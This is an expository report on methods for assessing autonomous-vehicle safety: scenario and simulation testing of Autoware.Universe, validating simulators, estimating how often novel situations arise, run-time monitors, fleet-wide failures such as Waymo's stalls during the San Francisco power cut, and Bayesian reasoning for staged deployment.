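In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software widely used in research, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. Their test combined fixed scenarios with importance sampling.

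The first half, which resembles a driving test, covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or to a pedestrian at a crossing, with between 33 and 99 cases for each. The software drove every case three times and failed a skill if it had a single collision. It passed six of the 14 skills. It never hit the pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the runs where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

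Those percentages cannot go straight into the exposure formula, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose more cases from the riskier end. A pass also depends on the testers' assumption that software that handles one case will handle similar ones, as set out in the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). In the cut-in test, the testers set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. That is optimistic, given the evidence Betschinske and colleagues cite that behaviour does not always change smoothly between neighbouring test points. A survey they cite found no method that guarantees that it will.

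In the second half, the software drove about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic, past traffic lights and through roundabouts. At risky moments, the simulation selected the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres more common. Liu and colleagues used weights to correct for this and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

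The human figure comes from Michigan crash data, which presumably omit many light bumps, whereas the simulation counted even impacts below 5 miles per hour. This difference cannot explain much of the gap, because the software's crash rate would still be about 46 times the human rate of 65 crashes per million miles mentioned earlier, which includes minor crashes. The result applies to Autoware.Universe, which Liu and colleagues do not present as equal to commercial systems such as Waymo's.

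The laps also revealed faults that the fixed scenarios had not. In one roundabout, the software replanned its path around a car that edged in and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position, and the developers fixed the fault after learning of it. Another time, the software stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street because its predictions didn't account for the other car's red light.

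The sampling may still miss some dangerous manoeuvres, because the simulation identifies them using a model of a human driver instead of the software under test. A manoeuvre that a person would handle easily but that confuses the software may therefore not be sampled any more often. Liu and colleagues mix in ordinary driving, which reduces this problem but can't guarantee that the tests will include every such manoeuvre.

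### How a simulator earns credibility

All these numbers depend on the simulator. The best way to check it is to use it to predict a result nobody knows yet, then measure that result on a track or road and compare the two.

Suppose the invented operator records its simulator's prediction of two collisions in 200 difficult encounters, then stages those encounters with a dummy that steps out late. The shuttle hits the dummy six times. If the prediction were right, the chance of six or more collisions would be less than one in fifty, so the simulator probably underestimates the risk of collision.

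The operator should adjust its forecast for the gap. The track result was three times the prediction, so the pedestrian term rises from 0.8 to 2.4 and the total from 2.0 to 3.6. With only six collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6.5, so the operator must also widen the forecast's range. Applying the same ratio everywhere assumes that the simulator is equally wrong about easy and difficult encounters, which a few easier track tests could check.

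Adjusting the simulator until it gives six collisions may improve it, but those 200 encounters can then no longer test it. In the traffic simulation used by Liu and colleagues, for example, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real 3.00, and Part II presents this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. But according to Part I, the team had repeatedly adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes so that their crashes would match the records. The agreement therefore shows that the adjustment worked. A stronger test would be to predict crashes in a town or year whose data weren't used in the adjustment.

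Op den Camp and de Gelder list what needs checking: the models of sensors, vehicles, people and surroundings, the scenario database, the sampling method and the dummies used on the track. Sensor models are among the hardest to check. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving Autoware.Universe the exact position of every object, so their crash rate reflects errors in its decisions but not in its perception. They also supplied exact positions when a real car running the software drove on a track among virtual vehicles. They describe the car's various crashes as consistent with the simulation, but they give no crash rate for the track, so the difference between the two rates can't be calculated.

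Testers can feed new software recordings from real drives, which contain real rain and glare, instead of artificial images. Betschinske and colleagues caution that this works only while the hardware stays the same. A camera with a different resolution or mounting position records the street differently, and even the vehicle's vibration can affect the data.

Simulated people cause a different kind of error when they do not react. In the cut-in test of Liu and colleagues, the other car keeps a constant speed once it starts to move across, whatever the tested vehicle does. This makes the test repeatable on a track. But a real driver who saw that the shuttle was too close might speed up or turn back, so the simulator would predict too many collisions. It can also predict too few, because scripted drivers never learn to take advantage of a shuttle that always gives way. The operator can at least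 run the important scenarios with road users who react and again with road users who do not, and report how far the results differ.

Testing real cars on a track avoids many of these problems but allows far fewer tests. Liu and colleagues also put a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software through ten cases, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms, and it passed them all. A system that failed one such case in ten would still pass all ten about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues say they only wanted to show that such testing is feasible.

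### How much road driving remains

Simulation is much cheaper than road testing, so manufacturers would like to use it instead. Betschinske and colleagues studied how much road testing it can replace. They started from a calculation in the standard ISO 21448. To show that its rate of harm is below a limit A, a vehicle must drive a distance of −ln(α)/A without a harmful event, where α is the accepted risk that a system above the limit passes by luck.

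The hypothetical shuttles would have to drive a million kilometres without an injury collision before testers could conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause fewer than 3 per million kilometres. If their true rate is 2, as forecast, they have only about a 14 percent chance of driving that far without one.

Betschinske and colleagues then assessed ten ways of reducing the distance. They asked whether the reduction could be calculated, what might make the result invalid, what was still missing, and whether testers could use the method without seeing inside the system. They say the ratings are their own judgement. Every method had a substantial shortcoming, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Scenario tests, for instance, have no accepted threshold for how much of the operational design domain they must cover. Importance sampling could in principle correct the results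 of tests on deliberately difficult routes, but they found nobody who had used it for this.

One of the two approaches they considered most worth developing, extreme value analysis, estimates the rate of collisions by extrapolating from near misses. A vehicle that often passes within a metre of pedestrians and sometimes within half a metre will occasionally hit one. In studies of ordinary traffic, Åsljung and colleagues got estimates consistent with accident statistics, using much less driving than counting collisions would need. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness, and they still had to collect the near misses on real roads.

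## Situations that no test contained

Every method described so far starts from situations that somebody recorded, staged or imagined. In service, the shuttles will also encounter others. A forecast about these new situations is justified only if something true of the studied situations is also true of them, and what that must be depends on how the new situations differ.

| What is new | Example in the invented town | Method | What must hold |
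|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of known situations | A wetter autumn | Reweighting | The shuttles handle each type of situation as they did in the tests |
| The combination of known elements | A child on a scooter, at dusk, on wet leaves | Combinatorial coverage and boundary search | Failures depend on a few elements at a time, and behaviour changes smoothly between tested points |
| The kind of event | A burst water main floods a street | Good-Turing estimate for how often; run-time assurance for what the shuttle does | Surprises keep coming at the same pace; some safe action is always available |

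The rows overlap. One dark traffic light is a familiar situation for a shuttle, but hundreds on the same evening may be a new kind of event for a fleet.

### A new mix of known situations

Suppose the forecast of one late braking in 250 came from 2,000 simulated pedestrians. The shuttle braked late for 4 of the 1,600 who stepped out on dry roads and for 4 of the 400 who stepped out on wet ones. The operator now expects a wet autumn, in which half the pedestrians will step out on wet roads instead of a fifth. It keeps the two failure rates and changes the shares:

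0.5 × 1/400 + 0.5 × 1/100 = 1/160

Statisticians call this reweighting. Each wet encounter counts 2.5 times (50 percent divided by 20) and each dry one 0.625 times (50 divided by 80). The arithmetic is the same as in importance sampling, but the operator has to estimate next autumn's weather to get the weights, whereas a tester who deliberately oversamples dangerous situations already knows them.

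The calculation assumes that a wet road in autumn is as hard for the shuttle as a wet road in the simulation. If the simulation contained only drizzle and autumn brings downpours, one in 160 is too optimistic. The operator can split "wet" into drizzle and downpour, which makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer encounters of each type.

Reweighting becomes less reliable as the old data include fewer relevant cases. If only two of the 2,000 pedestrians had stepped out on a wet road, each would now count 500 times, and the result would depend almost entirely on those two. The 2,000 encounters would then be equivalent to about eight equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights). The simulation never included snow, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no encounter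 to apply the weight to. A program that skips empty categories will still print a failure rate, but that rate assumes failures in snow are as frequent as the average across the other conditions.

### New combinations of known elements

Five factors could describe each encounter, such as the light, the road surface, the type of road user, what hides that road user, and how the passengers are travelling. If each factor has three values, there are 243 combinations. Testers could cover all of these, but not every combination of thirty factors.

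*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of a few values that a set of tests includes. The example has 90 possible pairs of values, such as "dusk and wet leaves". Each test contains ten pairs, so about a dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. The count must exclude impossible combinations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) excludes them by arranging the features in a tree, so that overtaking, for instance, appears only on roads with several lanes.

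The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage to an operator moving to a second town. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a variant that compares two data sets. The operator could use it to find every pair that occurs in the new town's traffic but in none of the old tests.

The method depends on failures needing only two or three elements to occur together. If the shuttle fails only for a child at dusk on wet leaves beside a bus, tests that cover every pair of elements may miss the failure. A combination also counts as covered after one test, although a shuttle that fails one time in a hundred will nearly always pass a single test. Engineers must divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges, and a shuttle that passes at 31 and 39 kilometres per hour might fail at 36. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage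 Metrics* (2023) acknowledges that other researchers have criticised the use of such measures for deep learning.

Testers cannot combine a factor that is not on their list. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, some of Waymo's driverless cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Low batteries and traffic jams are both ordinary, and a tester might well have thought of combining them, but probably few lists of road-surface conditions include fire.

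In a boundary search, the tester looks for the line between passing and failing. Suppose the shuttle stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, but not for one 10 metres ahead. The tester tries 15 metres, then halves the remaining gap each time, and after five tests knows the limit to within about 30 centimetres. This is very efficient if there is only one boundary. But the tester never tries distances beyond 20 metres, where a learned component may have an isolated pocket of failures. The roundabout fault in the Autoware tests was such a pocket, because it appeared only when two vehicles were in a particular position.

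### How often something new turns up

For new kinds of event, there are no test results to reweight or combine. In *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, a NASA report on gaps in software assurance, Schumann and He (2020) observe that engineers cannot write an unknown environment into the requirements, because an environment they could describe would be known. Engineers can still estimate how often new kinds of event will occur.

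The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and attributed partly to Alan Turing, does this from the log of past encounters. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain it by leaving out one observation at a time. Take one encounter out of a log of n and pretend that it is the next to arrive. It is new if its type does not appear among the other n − 1, which happens exactly when that type appears once in the full log. Repeat this for every encounter. The share that turn out to be new is the number of types seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of encounters:

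chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Algebra confirms this. If a type has probability p at each encounter, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n encounters is n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

average of f₁ / n = sum over all types of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The next encounter is new if it is of some type and none of the previous n were, which has probability:

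chance of a new type = sum over all types of p(1 − p)ⁿ

The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare types. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by less than 1/n, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

Suppose the invented fleet logs 10,000 encounters a day. After ten days it has logged 100,000, and 150 types have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is 150/100,000, or 0.15 percent, so the operator should expect about 15 new types the next day. The count of 150 could easily have been a dozen or so higher or lower by chance, which would change the forecast by about one a day. The rate should fall as the log grows, because fewer types remain unseen.

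This estimate requires only counts, not a list of possible new situations, but it depends heavily on how the operator defines a type. If every encounter is treated as unique, all 100,000 types appear once and the estimate is 100 percent. If the only types are "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "other", no encounter will ever count as new.

Real data show the same dependence. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to sort recordings of German motorway traffic into categories. They then calculated how many scenarios a tester would need to be 95 percent confident of having seen every category, including a hypothetical one that makes up a thousandth of traffic. The tester would need 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128. The 9,841 scenarios used to build the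 categories were therefore more than enough for 64 categories, but only about a third of the number needed for 128.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) found that ten scenario categories accounted for about 75 percent of the moments in its driving data. Adding one more category, "no vehicle ahead", would have raised this to 100 percent without any new driving. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) split 14 activities recognised by wearable sensors into 78 types, based on the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a finer division, about 95 percent of the observations belonged to types with fewer than five examples. The operator should therefore settle its types of situation before counting, and base them on what could change the shuttle's behaviour.

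The formula also assumes that encounters are independent. Suppose the shuttles pass an unusual set of roadworks 40 times in one week and never see anything like it again. The log shows 40 encounters of one type, so this single event adds nothing to f₁ and the estimate comes out too low. Pananjady and colleagues give an example of a process that tends to stay in its current state, where unseen types make up at least three quarters of the probability but the estimate can be close to zero. To correct for this, they ignore neighbouring encounters in the log when deciding whether an encounter is new. All 40 passes would then count as new, because the type does not appear outside that week.

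The formula also does not account for changes in the world. When a company starts renting out electric scooters in the town, new types of situation appear that had zero probability while the operator was counting.

Finally, the estimate does not measure harm. The 15 daily novelties might all be harmless, such as odd-looking dogs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing like an ecologist's survey of species, shows how to put an upper limit on the risk of injury. If an injury would count as a new type and none has occurred, the chance that the next encounter injures somebody cannot exceed the chance that it is new. For the shuttles this limit is 0.15 percent per encounter, about 2,500 times the forecast rate of two injury collisions per million kilometres. Counting injuries directly gives a tighter limit, since 100,000 encounters without one suggest, with 95 percent confidence,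 a rate below 3 in 100,000.

Pal and colleagues propose weighting each type of situation by its risk, but someone must then estimate the risk of a type that nobody has seen. Most of the harm may also occur in familiar situations. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is ordinary too, so this doesn't show that ordinary situations are riskier per kilometre, but it is a reason not to spend the whole testing budget on unusual ones.

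### When the whole fleet is surprised at once

An average of 15 novelties a day doesn't show whether they are spread out or arrive together. Suppose each of the twenty shuttles has a one-in-1,000 chance of halting in the road on any given day. If the halts are independent, the operator will see about seven a year, nearly always one at a time, and a tow truck can deal with them. If instead all twenty share a fault that halts them together on one day in 1,000, the average is still about seven a year, but all twenty halt at once about every three years. The operator then has about a 69 percent chance of seeing no halts in the first year, and could easily conclude that the problem does not exist.

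Shared software, maps, mobile networks and control rooms make such events likely. One happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped in traffic. Waymo described what happened in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and in more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026).

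The cars could recognise dark traffic lights and follow the rule to treat the junction as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions that day. But in uncertain cases, a car could send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and would wait for the answer. According to the filing, the first lights failed at about noon and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests began to rise far above its usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

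Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the regulator's definition of one that cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

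In its blog post, Waymo says it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too. Waymo doesn't mention this in either of its accounts, so it is unclear how much the network failures contributed.

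A small trial of the invented shuttles would have missed the problem. One supervisor answers their requests, taking a minute for each. During a power cut, a shuttle drives for about ten minutes before it needs to ask. With two shuttles in the trial, the supervisor is nearly always free and the average wait is a few seconds. With twenty, each shuttle gets its turn only every twenty minutes, so it drives for ten minutes and stands still for ten. At any moment about half the fleet is blocking a junction, although every shuttle is doing exactly what it did in the trial.

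Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's account of a city hearing in March 2026. The company would not tell the hearing its ratio of assistants to cars. Even with enough assistants, robotaxis can block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that this had happened and that somebody might have to free the cars in a particular order. Remote assistance that handles each car separately would struggle to do that.

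To forecast such events, the operator should list everything the shuttles share and ask what happens if it fails or slows down for all of them at once.

### People who learn from the system

As drivers learn that the shuttles always give way, they may pull out in front of them more often, and collisions can become more common even if the software, weather and streets stay the same. The operator forecast 2.0 injury collisions per million kilometres, 0.5 of them at junctions. Suppose 0.2 of that 0.5 come from drivers pulling out in front of a shuttle. If drivers do this five times as often, the 0.2 rises to 1.0 and the total to 2.8, nearly the average human driver's rate of 3.

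Reweighting can handle this as long as drivers only do more of what they did before. But people also invent new behavior. Teenagers might discover that a traffic cone in the road stops a shuttle, and the old data would contain nothing like it. If the operator then makes the shuttles more assertive, drivers who still expect them to give way are in more danger than before, at least until they notice the change.

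Users adapt as well. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) warn in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* that a system may work exactly as designed but pursue something other than what its users expect, and that this often becomes apparent only when untrained people use it. A passenger who has had fifty smooth rides may stop holding the rail, and a remote supervisor who has approved a thousand harmless requests may approve the next one without looking properly. The operator can also come to depend on others. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's officials and Waymo now agree that the company relied too much on police and fire crews to move stranded cars.

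The operator can forecast these changes to some extent. Each month it can log how often drivers cut in front of the shuttles, and compare streets where the shuttles have run for two years with streets where they have just started. If drivers cut in twice as often on the older routes, adaptation is a likely reason, and the operator can expect the same on the newer routes. The operator can also include adaptation in the forecast's range from the start, since people will probably change their behaviour. Unlike an enemy in war, other road users have no particular wish to defeat the shuttles.

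### Bounding behaviour instead of predicting it

Engineers can try to limit what the system does in any situation, including those nobody could predict. Run-time assurance adds a simple monitor to the complicated driving software. The monitor checks each planned action against a rule and hands control to a simpler fallback if the action would break the rule.

For the shuttle, the rule might be that it can always stop within the stretch of road that its sensors have confirmed as clear. The distance it needs is

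speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking deceleration)

At 40 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle's stopping distance is about 18 metres. At 20 kilometres per hour it is about 6 metres. If the shuttle is travelling at 40 and the clear stretch ahead shrinks towards 18 metres, the monitor makes it slow down. The rule is the same for a parked van, a fallen tree or a piano, so it also covers objects that no test contained. Engineers can check a rule like this far more thoroughly than a planner with millions of learned parameters.

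This protection depends on the monitor's assumptions. The sensors have to detect the piano, and if the monitor uses the same cameras as the planner, both may miss it. The brakes must deliver the assumed deceleration, which they will not do on ice. The rule also does not account for a child who runs into the clear stretch from the side, unless the monitor treats the space behind every parked van as occupied. Schumann and He expected autonomous systems to need more run-time assurance than ordinary software, but in 2020 they still saw gaps in how to specify it, how to build it in and how well it works.

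Novelty detection is meant to catch situations that such rules don't cover. A detector scores how much each input differs from the training data, and the shuttle becomes more careful when the score is high. Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of the 15 daily novelties and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary encounters. On a normal day it produces about 13 correct alarms and 100 false ones. If the shuttle stops for each alarm, the fleet makes more than a hundred stops a day, nearly nine in ten of them unnecessary. If it alerts the supervisor instead, all the alarms go to the same queue that a power cut would overload.

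A detector can also raise too few alarms. Pal and colleagues point out that it may classify a rare but valid situation as ordinary, even if the system has too few examples to handle it reliably. Monitoring for distribution shift would not reveal this either, because the mix of situations may not have changed.

### When stopping does the harm

A cautious system still has to take some action, and a road vehicle usually stops. Stopping is often right, but a stopped vehicle still takes up part of the road.

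In San Francisco, the cars detected something unusual and waited for a human, as a careful designer would want any one car to do. But SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

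On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, that some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions. Some people were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). AP reports that one passenger saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually climbed out alone. Police reported no injuries, though this was partly luck, since passengers were stranded on a fast road at night.

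Aircraft have the same difficulty. Bakirtzis and colleagues imagine a delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its wireless connection, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is underneath. The drone seldom loses its connection in a suburb. In a city, concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone has to land this way more often, and there is less empty ground. They conclude that an authority should approve each use for a specific context and keep revising the list of approvals. Designers can also change the fallback, for example by making the drone land only on chosen roofs.

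For a shuttle, a better fallback might be to clear the junction, then pull over where it won't block a fire engine, and stop in the lane only if that fails. But more elaborate fallbacks need more of the system to be working, and a shuttle with a broken camera may not be able to find a safe place at the kerb.

Waymo's fixes after the power cut mostly reduce how often the cars have to wait. The company told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, and that it can mark a region as blacked out. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said that cars in a marked region can cross dark junctions without sending a request (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This removes the bottleneck, but marking a region by mistake would affect every car in it.

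The repairs target power cuts, but the next unexpected situation may be a different one. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept encountering situations they had no set response for. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

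An operator can stage the effects of an earthquake, or of any other event that stops many vehicles at once while the phones are busy and the supervisors have too much to do. The invented operator could halt all twenty shuttles without warning on a quiet Sunday, with the mobile connection switched off, and time how long its staff take to clear the main street and the fire station's exit. The town should know how long this takes before it allows twenty shuttles.

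## Deciding how widely to deploy on limited evidence

Before a fleet enters service, it has at best a short record without accidents. Suppose the shuttles in the invented example finish their 20,000-kilometre trial without injuring anybody. The town must decide whether to deploy twenty shuttles, two, or none on that evidence.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

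(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule is the ISO 21448 distance formula solved for the failure rate.

For the shuttles, 3/20,000 is 150 injury collisions per million kilometres, fifty times the rate of the town's average driver, so the trial provides almost no evidence about injuries.

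*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet must cover 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Two thousand cars could do it in under eight months, but running that many cars would be closer to deployment than to a pre-release test.

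The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, and it would kill about 96 people over that distance. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare injury rates. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that, strictly, the mileage count also restarts whenever the code changes.

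"95 percent confidence" means that cars worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. People often misread it as a 95 percent probability that the cars are safe. To get a probability that the cars are safe, an assessor also has to say how likely their safety seemed before the driving began.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics combines such a prior belief with the record. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible death rate), and nobody can justify that much detail. When the record contains few or no failures, the invented details can determine the answer.

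Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. Their main example works like this:

1. The assessor names an engineering goal, ε, and a confidence, θ, that the cars meet it. The goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the confidence is 90 percent.
2. The assessor names the claim to be tested, p. Here it is that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.
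3. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with the 90 percent belief. The method picks the one that gives the claim the least support. For a clean record, this puts 90 percent of the probability exactly on the goal and 10 percent on a rate at the edge of the claim, only just bad enough to make it false. Much worse cars would probably have killed someone already, so barely unacceptable ones are the hardest to rule out.
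4. The assessor updates these two probabilities with the record of n clean miles:

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The good cars would have a 99 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the bad ones a 47 percent chance. After such a record, the formula gives the probability that the cars are good as 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), which is 95 percent. The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

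Most of that confidence comes from the prior, since cars that only match human drivers would pass the test nearly half the time. An assessor with 10 percent prior confidence needs 476 million miles. At just under 50 percent prior confidence, the formula requires about the same distance as the rule of three. At 95 percent, it requires no driving, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was supposed to provide.

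No amount of clean driving can support a claim stronger than the goal. Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that its cars are 1,000 times safer than human drivers, but the assessor believes only that they probably meet the goal of being at least 100 times safer. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the cars are exactly 100 times safer, and the manufacturer's claim is false however far they drive. To support the claim, the assessor needs separate evidence that justifies some prior confidence in the 1,000-times figure.

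The method also requires much more driving after a single death, with the distance in the main example rising from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst case is now that good cars would be almost perfect, failing only because of events such as a burst tyre, so one death is strong evidence that these cars are not good.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

According to Zhao and colleagues, an assessor could start by asking how many past systems that engineers verified to a similar standard turned out to be as good as intended. Simulation and a simple run-time monitor that does not rely on machine learning can each add to confidence in the new system.

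Systems that passed expensive checks have also produced bad surprises. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Their later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

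A manufacturer can also choose the prior to suit its schedule. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, raising the prior confidence from 90 to 93 percent cuts the required distance from 69 million miles to about 33 million, yet few people could explain why they are 93 percent confident rather than 90.

An authority can make this harder by asking somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch to give the figure before the test driving starts. It should ask how often that person's earlier judgements proved right, and it should also see the result for a more sceptical prior. The manufacturer must not count the same simulation results twice, first to raise the prior and then as part of the record.

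### Forecasting one period at a time

In the first month, the town only needs to know whether a few shuttles are likely to be safe until the next decision, not whether the shuttles will be safe for twenty years.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this idea to explain how airliners get approval. One type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand. Those tests cannot support a forecast for the whole lifetime, but they can support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If there are no failures in that time, the record supports a forecast for the next six months, with more aircraft. The paper offers this as a theory of what certifiers implicitly do, and proposes asking them whether they find it plausible.

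Bishop and colleagues use the same reasoning to plan the growth of a driverless fleet. In an invented example, a mine's driverless trucks have just completed a year without an accident, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that their software has no fault that could cause one. In the worst case, how likely is a second year without an accident?

If the software has no such fault, both years are certain to be clean. If it has one, let x be the chance that the trucks get through a year without it causing an accident. Then:

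chance of a clean first year = 0.9 + 0.1x

chance of two clean years = 0.9 + 0.1x²

chance of a clean second year after a clean first = (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

Nobody knows x, so the assessor looks for the value that gives the lowest answer. If x is close to 0, faulty trucks would almost certainly have crashed in the first year. If x is close to 1, they will probably get through the second year too. The most dangerous fault lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so x is about 0.487, and the chance of a second clean year is

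(0.9 + 0.0237) / (0.9 + 0.0487) ≈ 97.4 percent

For the next ten years, the top line contains x¹¹ instead of x², because the trucks must survive eleven years in all. The worst value of x is now about 0.781, and the chance of ten more clean years is

(0.9 + 0.0066) / (0.9 + 0.0781) ≈ 92.7 percent

The answer depends only on the ratio of the future period to the past one. If the mine's owner requires 95 percent confidence, a clean record supports a forecast about three times as long as the record. After a clean year, the trucks can run for up to three more years, and each further clean month extends the forecast.

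That period shrinks if the fleet grows, because more trucks use up the same allowance of driving sooner. If new trucks join at a steady rate from the start, a clean year supports only one more year instead of three. The owner can therefore control the risk by choosing how fast to add trucks.

An assessor cannot justifiably be 90 percent sure that software for city streets has no dangerous faults. *Bootstrapping confidence* suggests relying instead, for the first few months, on confidence that the accident rate is below some very low limit. In its example, a decision maker is 80 percent confident that test cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 percent chance of no accident in each step. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. If there are no accidents in those 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars may continue for another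 39 vehicle-months, or just over four months. This works only while the cars have driven so little that an accident rate at the limit would add almost nothing to the risk.

These forecasts assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and that trips are independent. A shuttle that completes the same loop a thousand times in sunny weather has not passed a thousand independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts independence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from it can change the result significantly.

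In the simple version of the method, a single accident reduces the worst-case forecast to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be alarming. But a large city fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and the method can't yet handle that stage.

### From silent running to a wider domain

The hypothetical operator could begin with silent running, in which a human drives the shuttle while the software computes what it would have done but controls nothing. This adds almost no risk, and it shows where the software's actions would have differed from the driver's.

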